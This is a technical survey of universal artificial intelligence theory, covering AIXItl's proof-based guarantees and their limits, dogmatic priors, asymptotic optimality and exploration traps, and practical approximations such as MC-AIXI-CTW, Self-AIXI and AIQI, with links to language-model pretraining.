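Hutter calls one program "effectively more or equally intelligent" than another if the first program's claim is at least as high as the second's in every cycle and after every history. He proves that AIXItl is effectively at least as intelligent as any program that has at most l bits, takes at most t steps per cycle, and has a proof of validity no longer than l_P.

The proof is immediate, since AIXItl always adopts the highest claim among these programs. In a rough gloss, Hutter goes much further and writes that if there is any computable solution to some or all AI problems, AIXItl is such a solution. This follows only if the solution comes with a provable estimate of its own reward, and programs C and D show what happens otherwise.

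Hutter acknowledges this limitation. A program may act well but take too long to justify its actions, or its claims may be true but have no proof of the permitted length, or no proof at all. He doubts that a program beyond a certain level of complexity could produce good outputs without some process of justification, but concedes that this justification might not translate into an estimate of expected reward. A chess program tuned by trial and error might win nearly every game even though nothing in it could be used to prove a useful bound on its expected reward.

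A larger gap is that AIXItl can switch programs every cycle, so following the highest claim doesn't guarantee a high reward. Suppose there are two cycles and two programs, X and Y. X's plan earns nothing in the first cycle and 10 in the second. Its claims are 10 and then 0, and the 0 is valid because claims may be too low. Y earns 3 in each cycle, with claims of 6 and then 3. AIXItl follows X in the first cycle and Y in the second, so it earns 3 in total, although Y alone would have earned 6 and X alone 10. A third program that finished X's plan with a claim of 10 would prevent this, but only if it also met the limits and had a short enough proof.

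Hutter acknowledges part of this problem. A program can steer events into a situation that only it can handle, just as a chess player usually finds it hard to take over someone else's game. He expects less trouble when the agent's life divides into loosely connected episodes, because a better program can then take over between episodes.

The expected reward behind each claim is also an average over the whole mixture, so AIXItl can do badly in a particular environment. Leike's proof that AIXI is incomputable gives an example. AIXItl is computable, so a computable environment can run it, give no reward while the agent's actions match AIXItl's, and give the maximum reward forever after the first difference. AIXItl gets no reward in that environment. Its actions there form one fixed sequence, so at least one of the two trivial programs "always L" and "always R" departs from it and gets the maximum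 from then on. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't guarantee any level of reward in a single environment.

### The cost of a cycle

Each cycle of AIXItl takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. For l = 100, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 programs, and a machine performing 10^18 steps per second would need about 40,000 years to run each for one step. A 100-bit program is about as long as 12 characters of text, and each additional bit doubles the number of steps.

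AIXItl therefore gets far more computing time than the programs it is compared with. If it has T steps per cycle, its guarantee covers only programs that use roughly T/2^l steps per cycle. A program that used all T steps might perform far better than any program AIXItl considers.

AIXItl also searches for proofs once, before the first cycle, which takes on the order of l_P² × 2^(l_P) steps. Hutter expects l_P to be much larger than l, because a proof about a program has to mention the program. Even with proofs of only 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, there are about 10^301 strings to check. He notes that for any reasonable number of cycles, this search takes far longer than running the programs.

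Hutter illustrates the difference between information and computing time with encryption. In the RSA system, a public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who knows the primes can decrypt the messages. The key determines the primes, so AIXI needs hardly any more information and could decrypt almost at once. AIXItl would have to compute the primes. Hutter says that no practical set-up time would be enough for this, although in theory a long enough one would let AIXItl find them once and for all.

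Hutter thought that a direct implementation of AIXItl would be possible for toy problems at best. He also described a way to remove the factor 2^l, but it makes the fixed part of the computation time even larger. The approximations of AIXI that researchers have run restrict the class of hypotheses instead.

### Whether AIXItl converges to AIXI

Hutter expected AIXItl's behaviour to approach AIXI's "in some sense" as the limits on length, time and proofs all grow. He reasoned that a computer can approximate the best achievable value from below. It searches for programs that fit the history, running each for a limited number of steps, and adds up the weighted rewards from those it has found. If rewards are never negative, later discoveries can only increase this sum, so the current sum is a safe claim, meaning one that doesn't overstate the best achievable value. Longer searches give higher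 safe claims, which approach that value. AIXItl can use these claims only if its formal system can prove that they are safe.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a case in which it can't. The formal system is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Kurt Gödel showed that such a system cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Leike modifies the universal machine so that in cycle k it first spends k steps looking for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. If it finds one, it outputs a claim of 2, above the maximum value of 1. Otherwise it runs the program as usual.

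Peano arithmetic can prove that if it is inconsistent, no program on this machine satisfies Hutter's condition. If it could prove that some program satisfies the condition, it would therefore prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. AIXItl therefore accepts no program, whatever the limits on length, time and proofs, and never has an action to take.

AIXI doesn't have this problem. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search never finds anything, so the modified machine gives the same output as the original for every program, and AIXI's prior and actions stay the same. AIXItl fails only because it relies on proofs. Leike's result extends to any formal system that can't prove its own consistency, so using a stronger system would prevent the failure on this machine but not on a similar one designed for that system.

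The result shows that convergence requires an assumption about how the proof system and the machine fit together. It doesn't show that AIXItl would fail on an ordinary machine, and Leike regards this one as unnatural. He calls AIXItl "needlessly complicated" and suggests running the limit-computable, near-optimal version of AIXI until the computing budget runs out. That version converges to AIXI as the budget grows and doesn't require choosing a proof system. At any finite budget, however, it has no guarantee comparable to Hutter's theorem, because there is no way to tell how close it has come to AIXI.

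Wyeth and Hutter (2025) are more favourable to AIXItl. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, they write that approximation from below can be used to show that AIXItl converges, depending on the strength of the proof system. They also extend the property from reward-maximising agents to agents whose utility function scores whole histories. The utility function must be nonnegative and continuous, and it must be possible to approximate it from below. The agent must also assume the worst possible continuation whenever a hypothesis stops making predictions. For nonnegative rewards that include 0, the worst continuation is no further reward, which gives the recursive value again.

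Approximation from below can fail if rewards can be negative and the agent treats the end of predictions as its death. A program found late in the search can then lower the total, so the current figure is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. Updating on evidence can cause a similar problem, because dividing by the probability of the history often makes approximation from below impossible. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the agent can skip the division, as AIXI's equation does. They add that their result does not directly improve on the earlier one for near-optimal AIXI, which needed only limit computability.

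## An AIXI that never explores: how far its optimality depends on the prior

AIXI has the highest expected reward under its own prior, but that prior depends on the universal machine used to measure program length. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to a forecaster's total prediction loss, but it can change almost everything an agent does. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some universal prior makes AIXI follow that policy for as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so.

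### A third program

Adding one hypothesis to the two-program world is enough to produce the problem. In the original world, L gives a reward of 0.5 in every cycle, while R gives 0 under program A and 1 under program B. Under the new program, H, L also gives 0.5, but choosing R once makes the reward 0 in that cycle and every later one, whatever the agent does next. Suppose H has weight h, and A and B share the rest in their old ratio of 2 to 1.

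An agent that always chooses L still earns m/2 over m cycles. An agent that tries R first earns nothing if H is true and the same as before otherwise, so its expected total is

(1 − h) · (2m − 1)/3.

Without H, AIXI tries R whenever it has more than two cycles left. With h = 0.2 it needs more than eight, and with h = 0.24 it needs more than 38. With h = 1/4 the expected total from trying R is m/2 − 1/4, which is below m/2 for every m, and a larger h makes R worse still, so no horizon is long enough for AIXI to try it.

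All three programs predict 0.5 for L, so choosing L never changes their weights, and the agent faces the same choice in each cycle with less time left. If B is true, the agent earns half of what it could throughout its life.

H reaches a weight of 1/4 if it is 3 bits long, the same length as B. If it were 10 bits long, its weight would be about 0.25 per cent, and the agent would still try R with three cycles left. The agent's behaviour over its whole lifetime therefore depends on a few bits in the length of a program it never tests.

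### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter do the same thing for any computable policy π in any setting. They start from an ordinary universal mixture, ξ, which is itself in their class of hypotheses because a program can approximate it from below. They then define an environment ν that produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first action that π would not take, ν gives zero reward forever. ν is also in the class, because a program can run π to check each action.

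The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ,

where ε is a small number. Every environment that had some weight in ξ still has some weight in ξ′, so the new prior is as universal as the old one.

While the agent follows π, the environments ν and ξ give the same probability to everything that happens, so the odds between them stay at 1 to ε. If the agent departs from π, it gets nothing under ν and at most 1, the maximum value, under ξ, so the expected value of departing is at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. Staying with π has the same value under both environments. Whenever that value is above ε, π's action is the only optimal one. With ε = 0.01, an agent that expects an average reward of 0.02 from π will stay with it, even if an untried action would give a reward of 1 forever.

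Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior because it makes the agent follow an arbitrary policy π, like a dogma, to avoid endless zero reward. The agent departs from π only when the reward it expects from following π is close to zero. A later version of the proof, in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives each environment its own twin that punishes departures from π. In the three-program world, H is the twin of both A and B when π is "always choose L".

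A dogmatic prior can make AIXI perform very badly even in easy tasks. Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and π gets every third bit right. An AIXI that is dogmatic about π earns an average of 1/3, less than it would earn by guessing at random. In a slot-machine problem, it can get stuck on any arm that pays anything. If the agent has a finite lifetime, for every policy there is a universal prior that makes that policy AIXI's only optimal choice.

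There are exceptions. An agent that cares only about the next reward still succeeds at sequence prediction, because threats to later rewards don't affect its choices. The self-optimising agents for ergodic Markov decision processes are also exceptions, since none of their hypotheses includes a permanent trap.

Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior, which involves no threat. For an agent that lives for m cycles, they design a machine whose programs all begin with m arbitrary bits. The machine uses those bits to flip or keep each of the agent's actions before passing them to the rest of the program. Averaged over all possible bits, the agent's actions have no effect on what it expects to happen. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. This construction is more contrived, because the machine has no program shorter than m bits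 and the effect disappears if the agent lives longer.

### Why prediction survives a bad machine

The invariance result for prediction still holds for the dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.01, ξ′ divides the weight of each ordinary hypothesis by at most 200, so predicting with ξ′ loses at most 8 bits more than predicting with ξ, however long the sequence. While the agent follows π, ξ and ξ′ assign the same probabilities to the next percept. An AIXI with this prior can therefore predict its own rewards very well.

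The agent is wrong about what would happen if it acted differently, and it never corrects this mistake because it avoids the actions that would reveal it. The constant that is harmless in the theory of prediction then determines what the agent sees.

Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, and one might object that nobody would choose them, but no one has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One proposal is to require short interpreters in both directions between the chosen machine and some reference machine. That would exclude machines that are dogmatic about very complicated policies. It is much less effective against machines that are dogmatic about simple policies, because Leike and Hutter's bounds on the interpreters' lengths grow only as π becomes more complex or ε becomes smaller, apart from a fixed amount for describing the reference machine. The proposal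 also leaves open which reference machine to use.

### Scores that depend on the scorer

AIXI is guaranteed the top Legg-Hutter score only if the score is computed with the same prior the agent uses. If the score uses a prior based on an ordinary universal Turing machine, some computable policy scores close to the minimum, and an AIXI with a dogmatic prior for that policy will score almost as low.

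The strange prior can instead be the one used to score the agent. Whatever machine defines AIXI's own prior, AIXI takes some first action. Suppose the scoring prior puts 99.9 per cent of its weight on an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also show that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", some scoring prior brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

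Pareto optimality avoids this problem because it compares policies one environment at a time, without weights, but every policy is Pareto optimal. Suppose a policy Q did at least as well as policy P in every computable environment and better in one. Then there is a history after which P and Q take different actions. Consider an environment that first reproduces the percepts in that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes P's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. P does better than Q there, which contradicts the supposition. The environment is computable even if P isn't, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action.

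### Giving up without a threat

AIXI can also stop exploring under an ordinary prior. In 2010 Laurent Orseau disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI would eventually perform optimally on average in every computable environment. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) explains that the key step in his proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring, and that the result covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior, even when all the environments are deterministic.

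Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, work through a simple case. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else it gives 0 forever. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to "forever", spreads the rest over all possible steps with later ones less likely, and discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. At the start, trying the uncertain action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries that action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability of "forever" is 102/103, and one more try has an expected value below 0.46, so the agent has no reason to try again. If the action starts giving rewards at step 1,000, the agent keeps collecting 0.5 and doesn't discover the change.

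No one designed this prior to produce this result. With a horizon of a few dozen cycles, a chance of less than 1 per cent doesn't justify a certain loss of 0.5. Stopping is the correct decision given the agent's beliefs and discounting, even though the agent forgoes half of the available reward.

### What any agent could guarantee

Lattimore and Hutter define two standards of optimality that don't depend on a prior. Both use the gap between the agent's value and the value an informed agent would have from the same position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero in every environment. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over its life so far shrinks to zero, so it can keep making serious mistakes forever if the fraction of time they take up shrinks to zero.

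They proved that no policy meets the strong standard across all deterministic computable environments if the discount function is computable. Suppose action L gives a reward of 0.5 and action R gives none. To meet the standard, an agent must eventually stop choosing R many times in a row. A second environment is identical up to that point, but in it a long enough run of R makes every later R give a reward of 1. The agent behaves the same way in both environments, so it never gets the larger reward.

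The weak standard is attainable for some discount functions. With a fixed discount ratio, Lattimore and Hutter's agent usually acts as if it were in the first environment on a list that fits its history. At step n, with probability 1/n, it starts a burst of random actions about log n steps long. The agent's horizon is fixed, so the bursts eventually become longer than the horizon, and each one then has some fixed chance of finding the best plan. But if the weight of the reward in cycle k is 1/(k(k+1)), the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. To rule out a hidden reward, the agent would have to keep running experiments about as long as it has already run. The share of its time spent on experiments would then not shrink toward zero, so no policy meets even the weak standard.

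They also proved that no computable deterministic policy can be weakly asymptotically optimal. Their proof uses an environment that runs the policy and works against it, as does the proof that AIXI is incomputable.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) note in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the impossibility of the strong standard applies only to deterministic policies. An agent that randomises can explore for long stretches infinitely often while the probability of exploring at any given step falls towards zero. Its expected reward then approaches the best available.

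### Agents that keep experimenting

Thompson sampling is the simplest remedy. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its current weight, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for one effective horizon, and then draws again. In the three-program world with h = 1/4, the weights of A, B and H are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. On average the agent draws B within four attempts and chooses R. If B is true, the agent then knows this and earns 1 in every later cycle. A worse prior lengthens the wait, but the weight of the true hypothesis doesn't fall to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it.

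BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore defined in his 2013 thesis, follows the Bayes-optimal policy most of the time but adds phases in which it ignores reward and seeks information. Inq, a later agent from Cohen and colleagues, decides at random whether to explore. Both rely on priors with finite entropy, so they have only a finite amount of information to gain and explore less often over time.

| Agent | When it explores | Guarantee in every computable environment |
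|---|---|---|
| AIXI | When exploring has the highest expected reward | None of this kind |
| Thompson sampling | When it draws a hypothesis whose best policy is something new | The expected gap shrinks to zero |
| BayesExp | When the expected information gain exceeds a falling threshold | The average gap shrinks to zero, if the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age |
| Inq | With a probability that depends on the expected information gain | The gap shrinks to zero, if the discount ratio is fixed or the discounting is similar |

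Cohen and colleagues call Thompson sampling weakly asymptotically optimal, but the 2016 paper proves only that the expected gap shrinks and leaves open whether Thompson sampling meets the weak standard. It also shows that Thompson sampling fails the strong standard. This is because the agent commits to a plan for a whole horizon, so it can repeatedly be partway through an experiment that it must finish even though it loses reward.

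These guarantees compare the agent with an informed agent that starts from the same position, even if that position is a trap the agent has fallen into. Regret is a stricter measure because it counts the reward lost relative to the best policy from the beginning. Leike and colleagues prove that the average regret per cycle of Thompson sampling shrinks to zero, but only if an agent can recover from its mistakes in the environment and the discount function is well behaved. The recovery condition is demanding with a fixed discount ratio, because the agent's horizon doesn't grow and recovery has to become faster over time.

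Extra exploration can also lose more reward than it gains. Suppose there are 1,000 possible slot machines, each with 1,001 arms. The first arm always pays 0.999, one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the first arm and loses 1 over 1,000 cycles. Thompson sampling tries about 500 arms on average before it finds the best one, and loses about 500. Never exploring is sensible here, although an agent that does so fails every asymptotic standard.

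### Destroyed or incapacitated

In the three-program world, drawing B rescues the agent if B is the true program but ruins it if H is. In H, Thompson sampling eventually draws B, chooses R and never gets another reward. It then counts as asymptotically optimal, because even an agent that knew the true program would get nothing from that position. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains hidden treasure.

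Cohen and colleagues proved a formal version of this observation. An event, such as the agent's destruction, is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan of some number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal and the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 an accessible event either happens or stops being accessible.

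The proof works because the agent cannot rule out a late reward. Suppose it tried some plan only ten times. There is a computable environment that matches the true one until the eleventh attempt and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's history is the same in both, so an agent that has to do well in both must try the plan again. The same argument applies after every later attempt, so the agent tries every plan infinitely often. If a plan carries a 1 per cent risk of destruction each time, the chance of surviving 459 attempts is below 1 per cent, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

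For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version of the result, in which the opportunities for destruction may continue but not at a steady frequency. They also state that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything, even in environments where near-maximal reward is available. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and didn't test it, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have to test it.

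The theorem doesn't establish when the destruction comes, and it could come too late to matter. "Incapacitated" is also a loose name for the alternative, because an agent that had somehow made itself invulnerable would satisfy the definition too. Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent in the real world that can't reach any means of destroying itself must have lost much of its power to act, but they concede that destruction could become inaccessible for reasons that have little to do with incapacity. The dilemma is most convincing for agents that, like people, could always seriously harm themselves if they tried. For such agents, AIXI's habit of giving up exploration looks reasonable, as Cohen and colleagues say.

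Their alternative is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, who needn't be an expert. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the action. When it doesn't defer, it maximises expected reward. They prove that the probability of deferring falls to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, provided its effective horizon stays bounded.

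Mentee was tested in a ten-by-ten grid where some cells dispensed rewards and others were traps that gave a reward of −30 in every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor, while deferring to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps. The other agents explored until they fell into traps. The comparison didn't include a plain Bayes-optimal agent, so it doesn't show how much of Mentee's advantage came from the mentor and how much from exploring less. Mentee's guarantee covers only its exploration, so it can still walk into a trap while following a plan it wrongly believes is best.

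### Capability without a neutral prior

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, although they allow that it may still serve as a gold standard. In 2010, Markus Müller searched for a neutral machine by trying to find a stable probability distribution over universal machines, based on how easily they simulate one another, but no such distribution exists.

A better search might exclude the most contrived machines, but it couldn't settle the choice between B and H. An agent that gives H a weight of 1/4 is too timid if B is true but prudent if H is true, and it can't find out which is true without taking the risk. No single policy is the most capable in both worlds. Calling an agent generally capable therefore requires saying how much each world matters, and AIXI is the best agent only relative to that weighting.

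An agent depends less on its prior where mistakes are recoverable, because enough exploration can eventually overcome a bad prior, though AIXI may not explore enough. Where mistakes are permanent, the agent needs knowledge from a source other than its own experiments. Cohen and colleagues compare this with childhood. For years, parents keep a child's surroundings safe enough that exploring might break an arm but not a neck, and by the end the child should know which risks never to test.

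## MC-AIXI-CTW and later approximations: what has been run and proved

AIXItl is computable but far too slow to use, so running an agent like AIXI requires a smaller set of hypotheses. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Veness, Ng and colleagues described what they call the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, keeps the structure of AIXI's equation but replaces its two computationally demanding parts. It uses a mixture of prediction trees instead of the sum over programs, and it samples possible futures at random instead of searching all of them.

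### A mixture of trees in place of programs

The agent writes its history as a string of bits, and a prediction suffix tree forecasts the next bit from the most recent ones. Suppose a tree has three leaves. If the last bit was 1, the first leaf gives the forecast. If the last bit was 0, the forecast comes from the second leaf when the bit before it was 1, and from the third when that bit was 0. After 1110 the tree uses the second leaf, and if it holds 0.3, the tree gives the next bit a 30 per cent chance of being 1.

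The agent learns the probability at each leaf by counting. After *a* zeros and *b* ones at a leaf, it estimates the probability that the next bit is 1 as (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1). This estimate starts at 0.5 for a new leaf, and three ones in a row raise it to 0.875. The history includes the agent's actions, so forecasts can depend on them, but the agent updates its counts only on the bits of its percepts.

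Since the agent doesn't know which tree is right, it mixes all trees up to some maximum depth D. Like the universal prior, the mixture favors simplicity, giving a tree with an L-bit description a prior weight of 2^(−L). The description uses one bit per node to record whether the tree branches or stops there, except that nodes at depth D need no bit because they have to stop. The three-leaf tree has five nodes, so with D = 3 its weight is 2^(−5).

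Context-tree weighting, an algorithm from 1995, computes the exact mixture of the roughly 210 billion trees of depth six or less without listing them. The one-bit descriptions give half the weight at each node to stopping and half to branching. The probability a node gives to its data is therefore half the counting estimate plus half the product of its two children's probabilities, and this rule covers every tree. A new bit affects only the seven nodes on a single path from the root to depth six.

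Veness and colleagues prove that a mixture like this predicts well if at least one of its hypotheses is a good model of the environment. For any hypothesis in the mixture, the mixture's total squared error is at most ln(1/w) plus a term for how far that hypothesis is from the true environment, where w is the hypothesis's prior weight.

The guarantee is of little use when no tree fits the environment. Restricting the agent to trees makes it fast but excludes most computable environments. For example, Solomonoff's predictor would make only a limited number of mistakes on the binary digits of π. A mixture of trees would keep guessing at roughly even odds because, as far as anyone knows, the last few dozen digits give no statistical hint about the next one.

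### Planning by sampling

In place of AIXI's full planning tree, MC-AIXI-CTW uses Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of an action from randomly sampled futures. Before each real action, the agent repeats four steps until its thinking time runs out:

1. Starting from the present history, move down the search tree built so far. Choose actions by a rule that balances promising actions against neglected ones, and draw percepts from the mixture.
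2. On leaving the known part of the tree, add a new node.
3. Continue with random actions up to the horizon.
4. Use the total reward to update the average at every node on the path.

The rule in the first step picks the action with the highest value of

average reward + C · √(ln T / Tₐ),

with the averages scaled to lie between 0 and 1. T is the number of sampled futures that have passed through this situation, Tₐ is the number that took action a, and C sets how much the agent favours neglected actions. Suppose L has an average of 0.5 after 90 samples and R has 0.4 after 10. With C = 1 the scores are about 0.73 and 1.08, so the search looks at R again. With C = 0.1 they are about 0.52 and 0.47, and it goes deeper into L.

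The agent also updates the mixture on the imagined percepts within each sampled future. It can therefore anticipate what it would learn from an action, and in principle it explores for the same reason as AIXI.

An earlier result on this kind of search implies that the estimated values converge to the exact ones as the number of samples grows, but it doesn't establish how many samples are needed for a particular accuracy.

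### Small games and a lot of random play

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on a range of domains with chance and hidden information, including a partially observable version of Pac-Man, and called the results "encouraging". In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee reran it on three of the smaller tasks. The first is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The second is Kuhn poker, a two-player game with hidden cards that uses a three-card deck but still allows bluffing. In the third, the agent has to find a goal on a four-by-four grid.

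Rock-paper-scissors shows why the agent needs to plan. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. An agent that always plays paper averages zero, because the opponent never wins with rock and so never repeats it. The best policy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then play paper. Scissors averages zero against a random opponent, but it loses to rock one time in three, and after each such loss the agent is certain to win the next round with paper. This policy averages 1/4 per round, but an agent that considers only the next reward has no reason to choose scissors.

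Kim and Lee mostly used Veness and colleagues' default settings, with shorter runs and fewer samples on the grid.

| Task | Horizon | Maximum tree depth, in bits | Sampled futures per action | Chance of a random action after 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 4 | 32 | 200 | 95% |
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 42 | 200 | 60% |
| Four-by-four grid | 12 | 96 | 40 | 61% |

The last column follows from the starting rate of random actions and how fast it decays. The 5,000 steps are the agent's whole learning period in this comparison. AIXI explores without a separate exploration rule, but here its approximation learned mostly from random actions. Random play works in games like these, where no mistake does lasting harm, but it would be a poor way to learn in an environment with traps.

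Kim and Lee say MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance on these tasks, but only with orders of magnitude more computation than they gave it. The tasks are very small compared with the class of environments AIXI's definition covers.

### Self-AIXI: forecasting one's own actions

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces most of the planning with prediction. It keeps AIXI's mixture over environments and adds a mixture over policies, which it uses to predict its own behaviour. For each available action, it estimates the total reward from taking that action now and then acting as predicted, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. It therefore maximises only over the present action, whereas AIXI's equation also has a max at every future cycle. Self-AIXI's choices become evidence about its own policy, so its forecasts of its later actions improve as its choices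 do.

The method can fail if the agent predicts that it will choose poorly later. In the two-program world, AIXI tries R because it plans to stay with R if R gives good rewards. If Self-AIXI is certain that it will return to L whatever happens, trying R is worth 1/3 for one cycle, against 1/2 for L, and brings no later benefit. The agent therefore chooses L however long its horizon is. This confirms its prediction, and it never sees the evidence that might change that prediction.

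Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI becomes optimal in the long run, but under assumptions that Kim and Lee, crediting Wyeth, call unjustified. Kim and Lee propose a version that takes a random action with a small fixed probability. They prove that in every environment in its mixture, this version's value eventually stays within a margin of the value an informed agent would have from the same position. The margin depends on how often the agent acts at random.

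The proof still requires the policy mixture to include the agent's own policy, a condition called a grain of truth. This is hard to meet because the policy is defined using the mixture. Known solutions use reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that can answer questions about agents that consult the same device.

The random actions reintroduce the problem of traps. In the three-program world, an agent that acts at random 1 per cent of the time will choose R about once every 200 cycles even when it prefers L. Choosing R rescues the agent if B is true but ruins it if H is true.

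### AIQI: predicting returns without a model of the world

Kim and Lee designed AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction). It is model-free, meaning it doesn't predict what the environment will do next. For each action, it predicts the return, which is the discounted total reward over the next H steps. It takes the action with the highest predicted return, but occasionally acts at random. The hypotheses in its mixture are ways of predicting returns from histories, and it updates their weights by Bayes' rule.

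The agent can't compute a return immediately. With H = 4, the return for step 10 includes the rewards from steps 10 to 13, so the agent must wait until step 13 is over. AIQI therefore rotates among several predictors, each of which sees only returns spaced N steps apart. With N = 4, the predictor for step 14 uses the returns from steps 10, 6 and 2, all of which are complete by then. The agent also rounds each return down to one of M levels.

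*A Model-Free Universal AI* proves that for any margin ε, AIQI can be set up so that, with probability 1, its value eventually stays within ε of the best available from its current position. This holds in every environment in a given class, provided that the predictors have a grain of truth for each of them and the effective horizon stays bounded, as it does with a fixed discount ratio.

The theorem requires demanding settings. For a margin of 0.1 and a discount ratio of 99 per cent, AIQI can act at random at most once in 10,000 steps. It needs returns over 917 steps, rounded to 10,000 levels, and 1,307 separate predictors. The theorem also doesn't bound how long the agent takes to get within the margin. With two actions and these settings, the proof's argument applies only once the predictors' remaining error is below about 10^(−1,682). The agent might do well much sooner, but the proof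 gives no reason to expect it.

The other convergence results for agents that plan with universal mixtures have the same limitation. They show that a computation or a learner approaches an ideal, but give no rate that could be used to predict a real system's capability. Genewein and colleagues add that brute-force approximations of AIXI would need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for linear gains in intelligence.

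Kim and Lee tested AIQI with context-tree weighting as its predictor, on the same three small tasks and with eight random seeds. For the same computing time, it earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW on all three, because it doesn't search through futures before each action. AIQI ran for 100,000 steps and MC-AIXI-CTW for 10,000, so the advantage is in computing time, and AIQI may well need more experience. The experiments are evidence that the design works on small problems, but they don't test the theorem, because they used only 2 to 12 predictors and at most 13 levels, and left out a gap between N and H that the theorem requires.

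An agent without a model is at a disadvantage when it learns from someone else's behaviour. Kim and Lee prove this using a task with short episodes. Choosing action 1 at every step of an episode earns a reward of 1 at the end. Starting with action 1 but later choosing another action earns nothing, and starting with any other action earns a small reward, say 0.2. Suppose the agent watches a player who always starts with action 1 but completes the sequence only 10 per cent of the time. The average return after action 1 is then 0.1, so AIQI learns to avoid it. An agent with a good model of the task could work out that continuing with action 1 would earn more than the player does. Hutter's theorem on self-optimising policies covers Bayes-optimal agents in this setting, but AIQI has no such guarantee.

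### Pretraining as approximate universal prediction

These designs increasingly replace planning with prediction. Genewein and colleagues connect this shift to how companies build large language models. Developers pretrain such a model by adjusting a neural network to reduce its log loss on the next piece of text, over data from much of the internet. Genewein and colleagues suggest viewing this as universal compression approximated with limited resources, where the approximation improves with scale. On this view, following AIXI's equation would mean adding explicit planning on top of the predictor.

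In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) trained standard neural networks to predict data generated by universal Turing machines. The programs run on these machines were limited in length and running time. Because the data came from many different programs, a network couldn't predict well by memorising one rule and had to infer from each sequence which kind of program produced it.

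The network with the lowest possible expected log loss predicts like the Bayesian mixture over whatever process generated its training data, even though its parameters stay fixed while it reads a new sequence. Suppose half of the training sequences are all 1s and the other half are fair coin flips. After three 1s, the sequence is eight times as likely to be all 1s as to be coin flips, so the Bayesian forecast for another 1 is 17/18. A network that gives any other number has a higher expected loss. If the training data come from programs drawn with probabilities close to the universal prior, the mixture is close to Solomonoff's.

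Grau-Moya and colleagues conclude that such data can train networks to learn universal prediction strategies, though their results were weaker on longer sequences. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) points out that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, often did best of all the networks on sequences up to the training length but often did worst on longer ones. One possible cause is how these transformers encoded positions, since they had never seen a position beyond 256 in training. The failure may therefore be due more to that design choice than to transformers in general.

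Genewein and colleagues say that the fair comparison for a trained language model is AIXI after it has processed the same training data, not AIXI before it has processed any. The choice of training data also partly serves the same purpose as the choice of universal machine in the theory. As a practical answer to the problem of choosing a machine, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources.

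*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that strong prediction is compatible with Solomonoff induction but isn't a test for it. Any good predictor exploits statistical patterns, and doing so doesn't show that it weights hypotheses by program length. The objection is right that benchmark scores can't establish this. It doesn't refute the claim about what a network would become if training reached the lowest possible loss on sufficiently broad data, which no real training run does.

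Genewein and colleagues call their arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". They note that today's models still have trouble with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning, and that researchers don't yet know how far current methods supply the planning part of AIXI. They also say the theory arguably wasn't the main driver of modern AI development. The success of language models is therefore weak evidence for the theory, since most of the developers of these models weren't following it. The theory offers an after-the-fact explanation of why training on broad data might produce broad abilities.

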